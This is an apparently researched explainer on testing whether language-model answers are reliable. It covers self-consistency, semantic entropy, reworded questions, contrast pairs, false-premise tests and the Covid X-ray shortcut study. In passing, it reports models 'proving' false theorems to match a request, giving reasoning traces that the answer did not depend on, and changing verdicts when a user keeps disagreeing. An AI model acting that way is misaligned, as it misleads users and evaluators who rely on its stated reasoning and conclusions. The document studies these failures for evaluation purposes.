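|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt ten times | 30 | 30 | Varies |
| New wording | Usually 30 | 30 | Varies |
| Same options, shuffled | 30, unless it remembered the letter | 30 | Varies |
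| Options 12, 18, 30 and 48 | 30 | 18 | Varies |
| Brother's 12 stamps | Usually 30 | 30 | Varies |

Only the new options expose the second-smallest rule. They replace 40 with 12, which is smaller than 30, so 30 becomes the third-smallest option. If the tester had replaced 40 with 36, 30 would still have been the second-smallest, so it helps to choose the new options with a particular shortcut in mind. None of the five changes reliably exposes the memorised answer.

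### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is *self-consistency*, the share of samples that give the most common answer. If a model answers 30 eight times out of ten and 18 twice, its self-consistency is 80%. *Measuring LLM Self-consistency* (Jacomy and Borra, 2024) uses the chance that two answers picked at random are the same, which here is 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

Both measures require a way to decide which answers are the same. That is easy for numbers, but "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings of words with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by measuring how much the meaning varies. They sample ten answers to a question and use a language model to group them, putting two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers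 in group *i*, then

semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

When all the answers mean the same, this is 0. For eight answers of 30 and two of 18, it is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. An even split among four answers gives 2 bits. (A more elaborate version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it, but it needs access to those probabilities and performs about as well.)

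The grouping can wrongly separate compatible answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes just "1998". The software put these answers in separate groups, which made the model look uncertain.

Ten samples also tend to make a model look more certain than it is, because they often miss its rarer answers. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, correct for this with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If *n* samples contain *k* different meanings, and *f* of those meanings occur only once, one estimate of the total number of meanings is *kn*/(*n* − *f*). For example, if seven of ten answers agree and the other three all differ from each other and from the seven, the sample contains four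 meanings. The estimate is then 40/7, or about 5.7, so the model probably has one or two more answers that haven't come up.

Researchers who test models on reworded questions often report *worst-case accuracy*, which counts a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. *Best-case accuracy* counts it if the model gets at least one version right. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) uses a measure that fits the problem of luck more closely. It starts with the questions a model first answered correctly and counts how many the model gets wrong in at least one of five rewordings.

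### How much answers change under rewording

Rewording questions usually changes a model's average score only slightly, but it affects individual answers much more. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from four benchmarks, all at temperature 0. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, both with the original wording and when the researchers took its most common result for each question across the rewordings. The result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) changed for 23% of the questions, but the model gained as many correct answers as it lost.

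Larger models gave conflicting answers less often. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1 did so on 15% of the questions, compared with 48% for the smallest model.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) used bolder rewordings, such as turning a problem into lines of code or setting it on a farm. Phi-4, one of the eight open models tested, got 93.4% of GSM8K problems right in their original wording. Its best-case accuracy was 99.2% and its worst-case was 38.2%.

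That last figure is less bad than it looks, because worst-case accuracy falls as the number of rewordings grows. Thakur and colleagues used an average of about 20 per problem. A model with an independent 95% chance of getting each version right would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Their set-up may also have made some models look worse than they are. Qwen3-8B got 48.0% of the original GSM8K problems right in their experiment and 93.2% in Faghih and colleagues' experiment. Different samples of problems can hardly explain a gap that large, so the cause is probably something else, such as the instructions or a limit on answer length.

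Grading can also make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. With a common automatic scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25% to 90%. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from rigid grading.

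This conclusion is convincing for average scores but less so for individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers to 300 of the questions, and only 73% of these were answered correctly every time or incorrectly every time across the 12 sets of instructions. The figure was lowest, at 52%, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, probably because a model is more likely to guess when questions are hard.

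Romanou and colleagues tested more recent commercial models. The table shows how many percentage points three models lost from their scores on the original questions under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
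| Padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Letting Claude reason step by step helped only a little. For the most harmful word changes, its average loss fell from 2.79 points to 2.38.

Romanou and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the wording and how much from differences in question difficulty. Suppose two models each average 80% on 100 questions. If one gets the same 80 questions right in every version, all of its variation comes from the questions. If the other gets each question right in eight versions out of ten, all of its variation comes from the wording, and any of its correct answers could easily have been wrong. Real models fall in between, with wording accounting for about half of the variation in most of the open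 models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones.

Even changes that carry no information can affect the answer. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine leading models classify texts, for example as safe or unsafe. They repeated each request, added a random string of characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, between 2% and 9% of a model's verdicts changed. The researchers had chosen texts likely to be difficult, so the rate for ordinary texts may be lower. The steadiest model, Claude 4.6 Opus, changed only 2% of its verdicts in these tests but 44% when someone kept disagreeing with it.

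### How well stability predicts correctness

Researchers usually use *AUROC* to measure how well stability predicts correctness. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer looks more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of model and task. It averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for an entropy that ignored meaning.

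In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared three of the changes on six benchmarks. Their irrelevant fact was a neutral sentence on the same topic as the question. For example, they put "Many tourists visited the ancient castle during the weekend" before a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace. The table gives AUROC scores averaged over 16 models.

| Benchmark | Repeating the prompt | Rewording it | Adding a neutral sentence |
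|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| FActScore (long factual answers) | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| MMLU statistics (multiple choice) | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

All three predict correctness much better than asking the models how confident they are, which never scored above 0.55. The three do worst on multiple-choice questions, probably because there are so few wrong answers that a model will often repeat one.

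The neutral sentence performed best on every benchmark, but Wu and colleagues' scoring method can miss guessing. They compare the spread of answers with the sentence to the spread without it. A model that guesses evenly among four options has the same spread in both cases, so it would look perfectly consistent. A tester who adds irrelevant facts should therefore also check how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same.

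In an older experiment, Jacomy and Borra asked models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each request in 32 ways. The 2023 version of GPT-4 gave the right date 54.4% of the time, but when all 32 of its answers for a person agreed, it was right 90.8% of the time. Agreement was much weaker evidence of correctness for Falcon-7B, a poor model, which gave unanimous answers for 20 people and was right about one of them.

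Thakur and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence in a correct answer predicts that the answer will stay correct when the question is reworded. When the model had given its own words an average probability of at least 95%, rewording still turned 18.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, compared with 38.1% when the average was below 85%.

### How many trials are enough

If a method errs at a rate ε, the chance of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − ε)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on ε is the value that makes this chance 5%, which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

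| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of one in four. To support a claim that the rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 trials with no errors. With one error, the upper bound on the rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, so the same claim needs about 475 trials.

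These figures assume that the trials are independent, but rewordings of the same question aren't. They share the same facts and right answer, so a model that has memorised the answer may pass them all. Some rewordings may also share a feature that makes the model fail. Jacomy and Borra made their 32 wordings by combining five small changes, such as moving the date format to the end of the sentence. A model that failed whenever the format came last would fail 16 of the wordings, but those failures would be evidence of only one problem.

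Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of trials. If there are *n* trials in total, with *m* rewordings of each question, and ρ is the correlation between the results on two rewordings of the same question, the effective number is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

The correlation is roughly the share of the variation that comes from the questions, which Romanou and colleagues put at about half for most open models. With a correlation of 0.5, 300 trials made up of 30 questions with ten rewordings each are equivalent to only about 55 independent trials. If the model makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is then 5.5% instead of 1%. For the commercial models, the correlation could be as high as 0.75, which would make the 300 trials equivalent to about 39 and raise the bound to nearly 8%.

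Thakur and colleagues dealt with the problem by resampling whole questions, together with all their rewordings, when they calculated margins of error. They also estimated how many rewordings a question needs. One rewording revealed 30% of the problems on which a model's results changed at all, five revealed 74%, and ten revealed 93%. Ten rewordings of a question are useful for checking whether one particular answer was lucky, but most of the effort in estimating a model's error rate should go into finding more questions.

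### Misleading failures and misleading passes

A rewording can accidentally change the right answer. If Mia has 48 stickers and someone rewords "gives away three eighths of her stickers" as "gives three stickers to each of eight friends", she has 24 left instead of 30. A tester who still expects 30 will mark a model's correct answer wrong.

The most harmful rewording in *The Wording Effect* may have this fault. It breaks a problem into a series of smaller questions, and models lost 48.9% of their correct answers with it, compared with 11.7% when blank space was added. In Thakur and colleagues' example, the original problem states that one book is 5 mm thinner than another. The rewording, which they print in shortened form, turns this into a question about how much thinner the book is. Phi-4 replied that it didn't have enough information, which was correct if the full rewording also leaves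 out the measurements.

Thakur and colleagues used only language models to confirm that the right answer hadn't changed. When they used different models to write and check the rewordings and grade the answers, the average share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0%. Faghih and colleagues had people check about 1,250 of their question pairs, and the annotators agreed that the questions were equivalent in 92% to 98% of cases. Still, if one rewording in 20 changes the meaning, about 23% of questions with five rewordings will have at least one that does. Reading the failures by hand removes most of the resulting false alarms.

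A low temperature has the opposite effect and can make an uncertain answer look stable. The software applies a temperature *T* by raising each word's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model answers without reasoning first, and at temperature 1 it answers 30 with a probability of 60% and 18 with a probability of 40%. At temperature 0.1 it will answer 30 about 98% of the time, and at temperature 0 it always will.

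*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) reports that a small model answered D to a four-option question whose right answer was B. The model was apparently certain, with an entropy of 0.000 bits in its choice of words. Five samples then gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. The two figures can't describe the same settings, because a word with a probability near 1 would have come up almost every time. A measure of uncertainty therefore means little unless the tester also reports the temperature.

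Rewording the question while keeping the temperature at 0 is more informative than raising the temperature for a user who runs the model at 0, since that user will never see the other samples. If 30 is only slightly more probable than 18, a small change in phrasing may be enough to reverse their order.

Some wrong answers stay the same across samples at any reasonable temperature. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied with AUROC scores between 0.82 and 0.92, but on the repeated errors it scored between 0.36 and 0.54, which is about chance or worse. The low scores follow almost by definition, because answers that all agree have no entropy. Larger models made fewer of the errors that varied but just as many of the stable ones, so repeated sampling can miss a growing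 share of the errors that remain.

Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't help with errors of this kind, such as misconceptions learned from training data. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58. Comparing different models can help. A larger Llama model consistently made only 9.6% of the stable errors that one Qwen model made. In *Jagged Judges*, agreement among the nine models was also the best quick indicator of which verdicts would change.

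Memorised answers are harder to detect because they are correct, but rewording the question sometimes reveals them. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that most models score lower on reworded benchmark questions than on the originals. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two models with 7 billion parameters lost between 6 and 10 percentage points on reworded school science questions. The models may have memorised the originals, but the rewordings may also have been harder to understand. If memory were the main cause, models should lose more on older benchmarks, which have had longer to enter training data. The first paper found a trend in that direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

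A model can also recognise a memorised question when it is reworded. If it has memorised 30 as the answer to the sticker question, it can give that answer to every rewording that keeps the meaning and be right each time.

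## Changing the true answer to see whether the model follows

A model that has memorised 30 as the answer to the sticker question can be right however the question is reworded, but repeating 30 will be wrong if the question is changed to have a different answer. Such a change tests whether the model's answer depends on the facts.

### Building a pair

The tester takes a question that the model answered correctly and makes the smallest edit that changes the correct answer, leaving the rest of the wording, the layout and the options as they were. The two versions form a *contrast pair*. The tester then runs the model several times on each version and counts how often it still gives the old answer to the edited one.

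*On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) sets out rules for editing a puzzle so that its answer changes. Its puzzles are about people who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and an edit changes all or part of what one person says. The new puzzle must look much like the original, depend on the same principle and be about as hard. It must also have exactly one solution, different from the original solution.

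If the tester changes the number of stickers from 48 to 64, Mia gives away three eighths of them, which is 24, and keeps 40. The table shows how this change affects two of the models that answered 30 to the original question, whose options were 18, 30, 40 and 48.

| Changed question | Options | Right answer | Remembers 30 | Picks the second-smallest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 stickers, gives away three eighths | 24, 40, 56, 64 | 40 | Fails, as 30 isn't offered | 40 |
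| 64 stickers, gives away three eighths | 18, 30, 40, 48 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 64 stickers, gives away five eighths | 24, 40, 56, 64 | 24 | Fails, as 30 isn't offered | 40 |

In the first row, the tester has rewritten the options by the original recipe: the number given away, the number left, the total minus 8, and the total. The shortcut still works because the cue still marks the correct answer. Keeping the original options separates the cue from the correct answer, since the new answer, 40, is already among them. It also keeps the old answer, 30, so a model that relies on memory can reveal this by choosing it. Without that option, the model would have to answer some other way, and might do the sum.

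### The pair score

The *pair score* is the share of pairs in which the model gets both versions right. Suppose three models each answer 100 pairs of four-option questions. The first can work out 75 of the problems and gets both versions of the other 25 wrong. The second has memorised all 100 original answers but can work out only 50 of the changed versions, and the third guesses every answer.

| Model | Originals right | Changed versions right | Accuracy on all 200 | Pair score |
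|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works out 75 problems | 75 | 75 | 75% | 75% |
| Remembers the originals | 100 | 50 | 75% | 50% |
| Guesses | 25 | 25 | 25% | 6% |

An ordinary benchmark, which contains only the originals, would rank the second model first. Including the changed versions in the average produces a tie. The pair score puts the first model ahead because the second answered 50 originals correctly but got their changed versions wrong. The difference between accuracy and pair score is even clearer when there are only two possible verdicts. If each pair consists of a healthy patient and an ill one, a program that always answers "healthy" has an accuracy of 50% and a pair score of zero.

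Many studies publish only the total score for each version. If a model answers a share *a* of the originals and a share *b* of the changed versions correctly, its pair score is at most the smaller of *a* and *b*, and at least *a* + *b* − 1.

Random slips also lower the pair score. A model with an independent 90% chance of getting each version right will get both right only 81% of the time, even if it never ignores a change. To allow for this, the tester can ask the original question twice and score the two replies as a pair. The original and changed versions give evidence that the model ignores changes only if their pair score is lower than the score for the repeated question.

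### Changing the numbers

The best-known test of this kind is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues released in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with 50 different sets of names and numbers. The 25 models they tested generally did worse on the new versions than on the originals, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't really reasoning.

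*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of those models. After allowing for the correlation between versions of the same problem, it found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, and controlling for their size removed the significance for four of the eight.

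The remaining drops seem to have different causes. When phi-2, a small model, could write a short program to do the arithmetic, it did as well on the new versions as on the originals, so its drop probably came from arithmetic errors. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

This is good evidence against a sweeping conclusion about language models, but it doesn't show that the other 12 models are free of the problem. With only 100 original problems, a drop of a few points is hard to distinguish from chance. All 20 models are also old and have fewer than 30 billion parameters.

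*DS-1000* (2022), a benchmark of programming questions, made some edits that left the reference solution unchanged and others that changed it. The score of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, fell by 3.4% with the first kind and 9.0% with the second. The first kind is a useful control because any edit can confuse a model, so the gap between the two drops is better evidence about memorization than either drop alone. *DS-1000* also rewrote some problems to be harder for people and treated those separately.

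A small edit can also change which method works. For example, a standard trick shows that the smallest value of *x* + 4/*x* for positive *x* is 4. If the question adds that *x* must be at least 3, the trick still gives 4, but the right answer is 4⅓. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) made both simple and deeper changes to 279 of the hardest problems in a well-known collection of competition mathematics. Every model did worse on the deeper changes. Many errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking that it still fitted, and showing the model the original problem with its solution could make this worse. Changing only the numbers might not have exposed these errors, because the models hadn't just memorised answers.

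### Changing the premises

A change can also leave a question with no answer, in which case the model should say so. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, made changes of this kind to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. The four models detected missing essential information in 92% to 95% of cases. Three of them detected impossible premises in only 7% or 8% of cases, and otherwise carried on with the arithmetic. One of the three was o4-mini, which got 98% of the original problems right. Phi4-mini, the weakest model on the original problems, detected the most impossible premises, at 47%.

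The low figures may partly reflect the setup. The instructions asked for a final number, which discourages a model from objecting. Word problems are also fictional, so a model may go along with a strange premise that it would reject elsewhere.

False theorems avoid this difficulty, because someone who asks for a proof wants to know if there isn't one. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev collected problems from mathematics competitions held that year. They gave a language model each problem with its solution and had it write a plausible but false version. A former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined or discarded the results, leaving 501. In one, the original task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the false version is to prove that it has none.

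GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" 28.5% of the false statements, while DeepSeek-V3.1 "proved" 70.1%. Models did this more often on problems whose original version they couldn't solve, so some of the failures may come from difficulty rather than a tendency to agree. For proof problems, Petrov and colleagues report separate rates for the originals each model solved and those it didn't, which is enough to estimate a pair score.

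| Model | Proved the original | Didn't "prove" the false version | Both (estimated pair score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% | 56% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 33% | 62% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 20% | 43% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 27% | 33% | 11% |
| A model that refuses every request | 0% | 100% | 0% |

GPT-5 resists false statements better than Gemini 3 Pro does, but Gemini scores higher on pairs because it can prove more of the true ones. The estimates are generous because the third column includes replies that proved the corrected theorem without mentioning the error. They also rely on a small model's judgement of which original proofs were valid.

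In another experiment, the researchers asked Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, to prove the opposite of each false statement, and it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. When asked to prove the false statements themselves, it had also tried to in more than half of the cases. Its conclusion therefore often depended on the request rather than the mathematics. Telling a model to check the problem first sometimes helps, and doing so lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of false proofs by 34.4 percentage points.

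Newer models do much better. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) run a monthly test called BrokenArXiv, which prompts models to try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. A reply scores zero for claiming a proof, one for silently changing the claim, two for admitting failure or openly changing the claim, and three for saying that the claim is false. The table gives the results for October 2026, next to those for a companion test that requires exact answers to research questions.

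| Model | Exact answers | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Opus 5.5 | 79.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 83.0% | 39.8% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| A model that always admits failure | 0% | 66.7% |

Gemini 4 Argon beats Opus 5.5 at finding answers but scores about half as high on false claims, so accuracy on one task poorly predicts accuracy on the other.

The last row shows why a high score on false claims isn't yet evidence of sensitivity. In August, GPT-6 Astra never claimed a proof in its 168 replies. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it couldn't prove it in the other 91. Saying so is honest and useful to a mathematician, but a model might say the same about a true statement that was too hard for it. To check, a tester would have to pair each false claim with a true one of similar difficulty.

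### Removing the right option

In a multiple-choice test, the tester can change the right answer without changing the wording of the question. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. All six models reasoned step by step. The last column gives the lowest and highest pair scores that the totals allow.

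| Model | Original questions right | Changed questions right | Possible pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 | 57 of 68 | 76–84% |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 | 54 of 68 | 75–79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 | 42 of 68 | 50–62% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 | 40 of 68 | 51–59% |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 | 33 of 68 | 34–49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 | 29 of 68 | 24–43% |

A model can't repeat its old answer in this test, because that answer is no longer an option. If it got the original question right but fails the changed one, it has chosen a treatment or diagnosis that it didn't choose before. Bedi and colleagues take the drops in accuracy as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning, since the patient's condition hasn't changed.

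That is one explanation, but the changed question is also harder. A doctor can choose the best of four treatments by ranking them, but to choose "none" the doctor has to be sure that all the others are wrong, which is a matter of degree when a question asks for the best next step. Models may also have learned from other exams that "none" is seldom right. As a control, the same phrase could replace a wrong option in another set of questions. If a model avoids "none" when it is right but still answers correctly when "none" is wrong, the phrase itself is probably causing the errors.

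The two models that Bedi and colleagues classify as reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy. The tests date from March and April 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Removing the evidence

The simplest way to change a question that includes a picture is to remove the picture. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96.1% on image-based questions from Japan's national medical examination and 97.6% on the rest. These scores don't show how much the images contributed, because the written case history may be enough to identify the diagnosis, or the question may have been in the model's training data.

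Suppose a model gets 96 of 100 such questions right with the images and 60 without them. At least 36 of its correct answers depended on the images. The other 60 may not have, and a tester would have to read those questions to see whether the text was enough. If it wasn't, the model should say that something is missing when it gets the question without the image. A model that names a diagnosis anyway would probably have named the same one whatever the scan showed.

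Replacing the image with another patient's is a stronger test if the new image makes a different option correct. Because the changed question still has a correct answer, the tester can calculate a pair score, and a model can't pass just by reporting that the image is missing.

The tester can also keep the image and change what the question assumes about it. For example, the tester might show a photograph of a red bus and ask where the blue bus is going. In *Judge Before Answer*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) generated questions with true and false premises about the same kinds of picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of four small open models, scored 75.9% overall at telling true premises from false ones. It did worst on premises about relations and context, such as where things are or what people are doing.

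### The Covid X-ray study

The classic example of a shortcut exposed by altered images involves medical image classifiers, not language models. In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that could detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected a flaw in the data, because the groups had taken their Covid-positive X-rays from one source and their negative ones from another. Any difference between the sources, even one unrelated to the disease, would therefore predict the right answer perfectly.

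The three researchers trained a typical network on similar data. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 taken at a single American hospital. The network did very well on new images from these two sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain.

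This drop could have happened because the disease was harder to see in the Spanish X-rays. Journals tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while the Spanish patients counted as positive if a laboratory test found the virus, even if their lungs looked normal. So DeGrave and colleagues repeated the test, counting an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid in it, and the drop remained. Simpler networks had the same problem, as did networks trained on the Spanish images, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region.

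To find out what the network was using, the researchers first made *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the network's prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, the diaphragm, and the small markers that label the left or right side of the body.

Next they trained another set of networks to make counterfactual images, altering negative X-rays to look like ones from the positive source, and the reverse. These networks clouded or cleared the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and changed the brightness at the edges. The Covid classifier reliably reversed its prediction on the altered images. This confirmed that the altered features mattered, but it didn't show how much the lungs and the markers each contributed, because they had changed together.

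Finally, the researchers changed one cue at a time. They swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray, leaving the lungs unchanged. The model's log odds of Covid rose by 13.85 for the negative image, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders usually appeared in images from the positive source. This raised the log odds by 6.57, multiplying the odds by about 700.

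A side marker has nothing to do with whether someone has Covid, so these edits change the cue and keep the true answer fixed, the reverse of the sticker test. Either kind of edit can separate the cue from the true answer, which the original data never did. Rewriting the options by the same method didn't separate them either, because the second-smallest option was still always right.

Testing at a new hospital isn't always enough to reveal a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and whether the image was taken from the front or the back, in X-rays from other hospitals. If either is correlated with Covid at both the old and new hospitals, a network that relies on it will pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of the networks' original performance came from signs of the disease.

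The Allen School (2021), the researchers' department at the University of Washington, reported that at least one such system had reached several hospitals, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use was rare or nonexistent. The researchers' main advice was to collect better data, with each hospital supplying both positive and negative cases (Physics World, *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*).

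### When a pair misleads

The most common fault in these tests is that the edit also makes the question harder. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic had this effect by accident, and "None of the other answers" probably does too. The errors offer a clue to the cause, because a model that relies on memory should repeat the old answer, while one that finds the new question hard should make a variety of mistakes. For numerical questions, the tester can also include edits that should make the arithmetic easier, such as replacing 48 stickers with 16. If the model still does worse on those, difficulty is an unlikely explanation.

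Edits can also produce inputs unlike anything the model will receive in use. DeGrave and colleagues compared each of their edits with 1,000 others that pasted in random patches of the same size. The marker swap changed the model's output for the negative image more than nearly all of the random patches did, but their significance figure implies that about four patches changed it more. A classifier whose output changes when a meaningless patch is pasted onto an X-ray may just be reacting to damage. Without the random patches, a tester could have mistaken such a reaction for evidence about the markers.

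A third problem is that published variants can end up in training data. A model may then memorise both halves of a pair, which makes its pair score no more informative than an ordinary benchmark score. Changing the numbers again helps only partly, since a model can learn the template. Dekoninck and colleagues write new questions from recent papers each month and retire them after three months. They also cut off internet access during the test, because the source papers are public. They report that scores on questions from before and after a model's release are almost always very consistent, which suggests that leaks haven't had much effect so far.

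Training on questions of the same type is harder to rule out. When Qwen3.5-2B, a small model, was trained on almost 6,000 questions made from older papers, its score on a true-or-false version of BrokenArXiv rose by 10.6 percentage points, but its score on exact answers rose by only 2.8. The model may have become better at judging claims or learned to recognize how people write false ones. The second explanation is less likely if the true and false versions of each claim differ by a single word.

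Cues that nobody has thought of are the hardest problem. DeGrave and colleagues could swap side markers because the markers were visible. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* looked for subtler cues with networks that each specialised in one possible shortcut. If such a network could tell positive from negative X-rays in a dataset, the dataset contained that shortcut. In COVIDx, a widely available set of Covid X-rays, the positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast. Three sets curated by medical professionals had neither difference, but they could still contain cues for which there was no specialised network.

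The same limit applies to the sticker question. A tester who hasn't thought of the second-smallest rule could change the number of stickers a hundred times, rewrite the options the same way each time, and still record a perfect pair score.

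## Checking the reasoning and whether the answer depends on it

A model that answers the sticker question by picking the second-smallest option might mention that rule in its reasoning trace, or the trace might contain a correct derivation of 30 that played no part in the choice. A tester therefore has to check both whether the written reasoning is sound and whether the answer depended on it.

### Sound steps and steps that matter

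Each can hold without the other, as the table shows.

| | The answer depends on the steps | The answer doesn't depend on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | A model works out three eighths of 48, subtracts it and gets 30 | A model remembers 30, then writes the same derivation |
| Unsound steps | A model strikes out the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | A model remembers 1/4, then explains it by striking out the 6s |

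A process grader who sees only the steps can tell whether the reasoning is sound, but not whether the answer depends on it.

A trace that Mang and colleagues print from their small model seems to belong in the bottom right. The problem asks for every pair of functions *f* and *g*, from the positive integers to the positive integers, that satisfies a complicated equation. After two wrong guesses, the model tries *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 without explaining where the pair came from. This is the right answer, but the model checks it only for *n* = 1. Then, to show that no other pair works, it miscalculates *f*(*f*(*n*)) as *n*² and concludes that *n*² + 1 = *n* + 1 isn't true for all *n*. Read literally, this step rules out the pair the model has just found. The model still gives that pair as the only solution, so its answer is very unlikely to have depended on the step.

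### Human and model judges

The most direct way to check soundness is to have an expert read every step, but experts overlook things. The judges who marked proofs for Dekoninck and colleagues worked from written rules about which omissions to accept, and they could abstain or flag a verdict as uncertain. They flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs. When two judges disagreed, it was usually because one had missed an error, so clearer rules would not have helped much. Partway through, the researchers began giving the judges a list of possible problems written by o4-mini, without its verdict. The judges said the list made them faster and more accurate, and they didn't become significantly more likely to agree with o4-mini's own verdicts.

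The best model judge in that study, GPT-5, matched 89.3% of the human verdicts. Allowing for the human judges' errors, it was probably right about 94% of the time, if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Other models did much worse. GPT-4.1 matched 61.4% of the verdicts, while a judge that rejected every proof would have matched 64%, because only 36% of the proofs were correct. Three of the four models tested on their own proofs judged them less accurately than other models' proofs, so asking a model to check its own trace is a poor substitute for asking a different model. For example, o3 judged 76.9% of its own proofs correctly, compared with 83.1% of proofs overall.

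Even a judge that is right 90% of the time can give a misleading picture when flaws are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 correct answers rest on unsound reasoning. The judge flags 90 of those, but it also flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. The apparent rate of unsound reasoning is 18% instead of 10%, and half of the flags are wrong. If the judge's error rate *e* is known and is the same for sound and unsound reasoning, a tester can correct the overall rate:

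true share = (flagged share − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

Here that is (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80, or 10%. The correction doesn't show which flags are right, so a second reader has to decide whether a particular answer was lucky.

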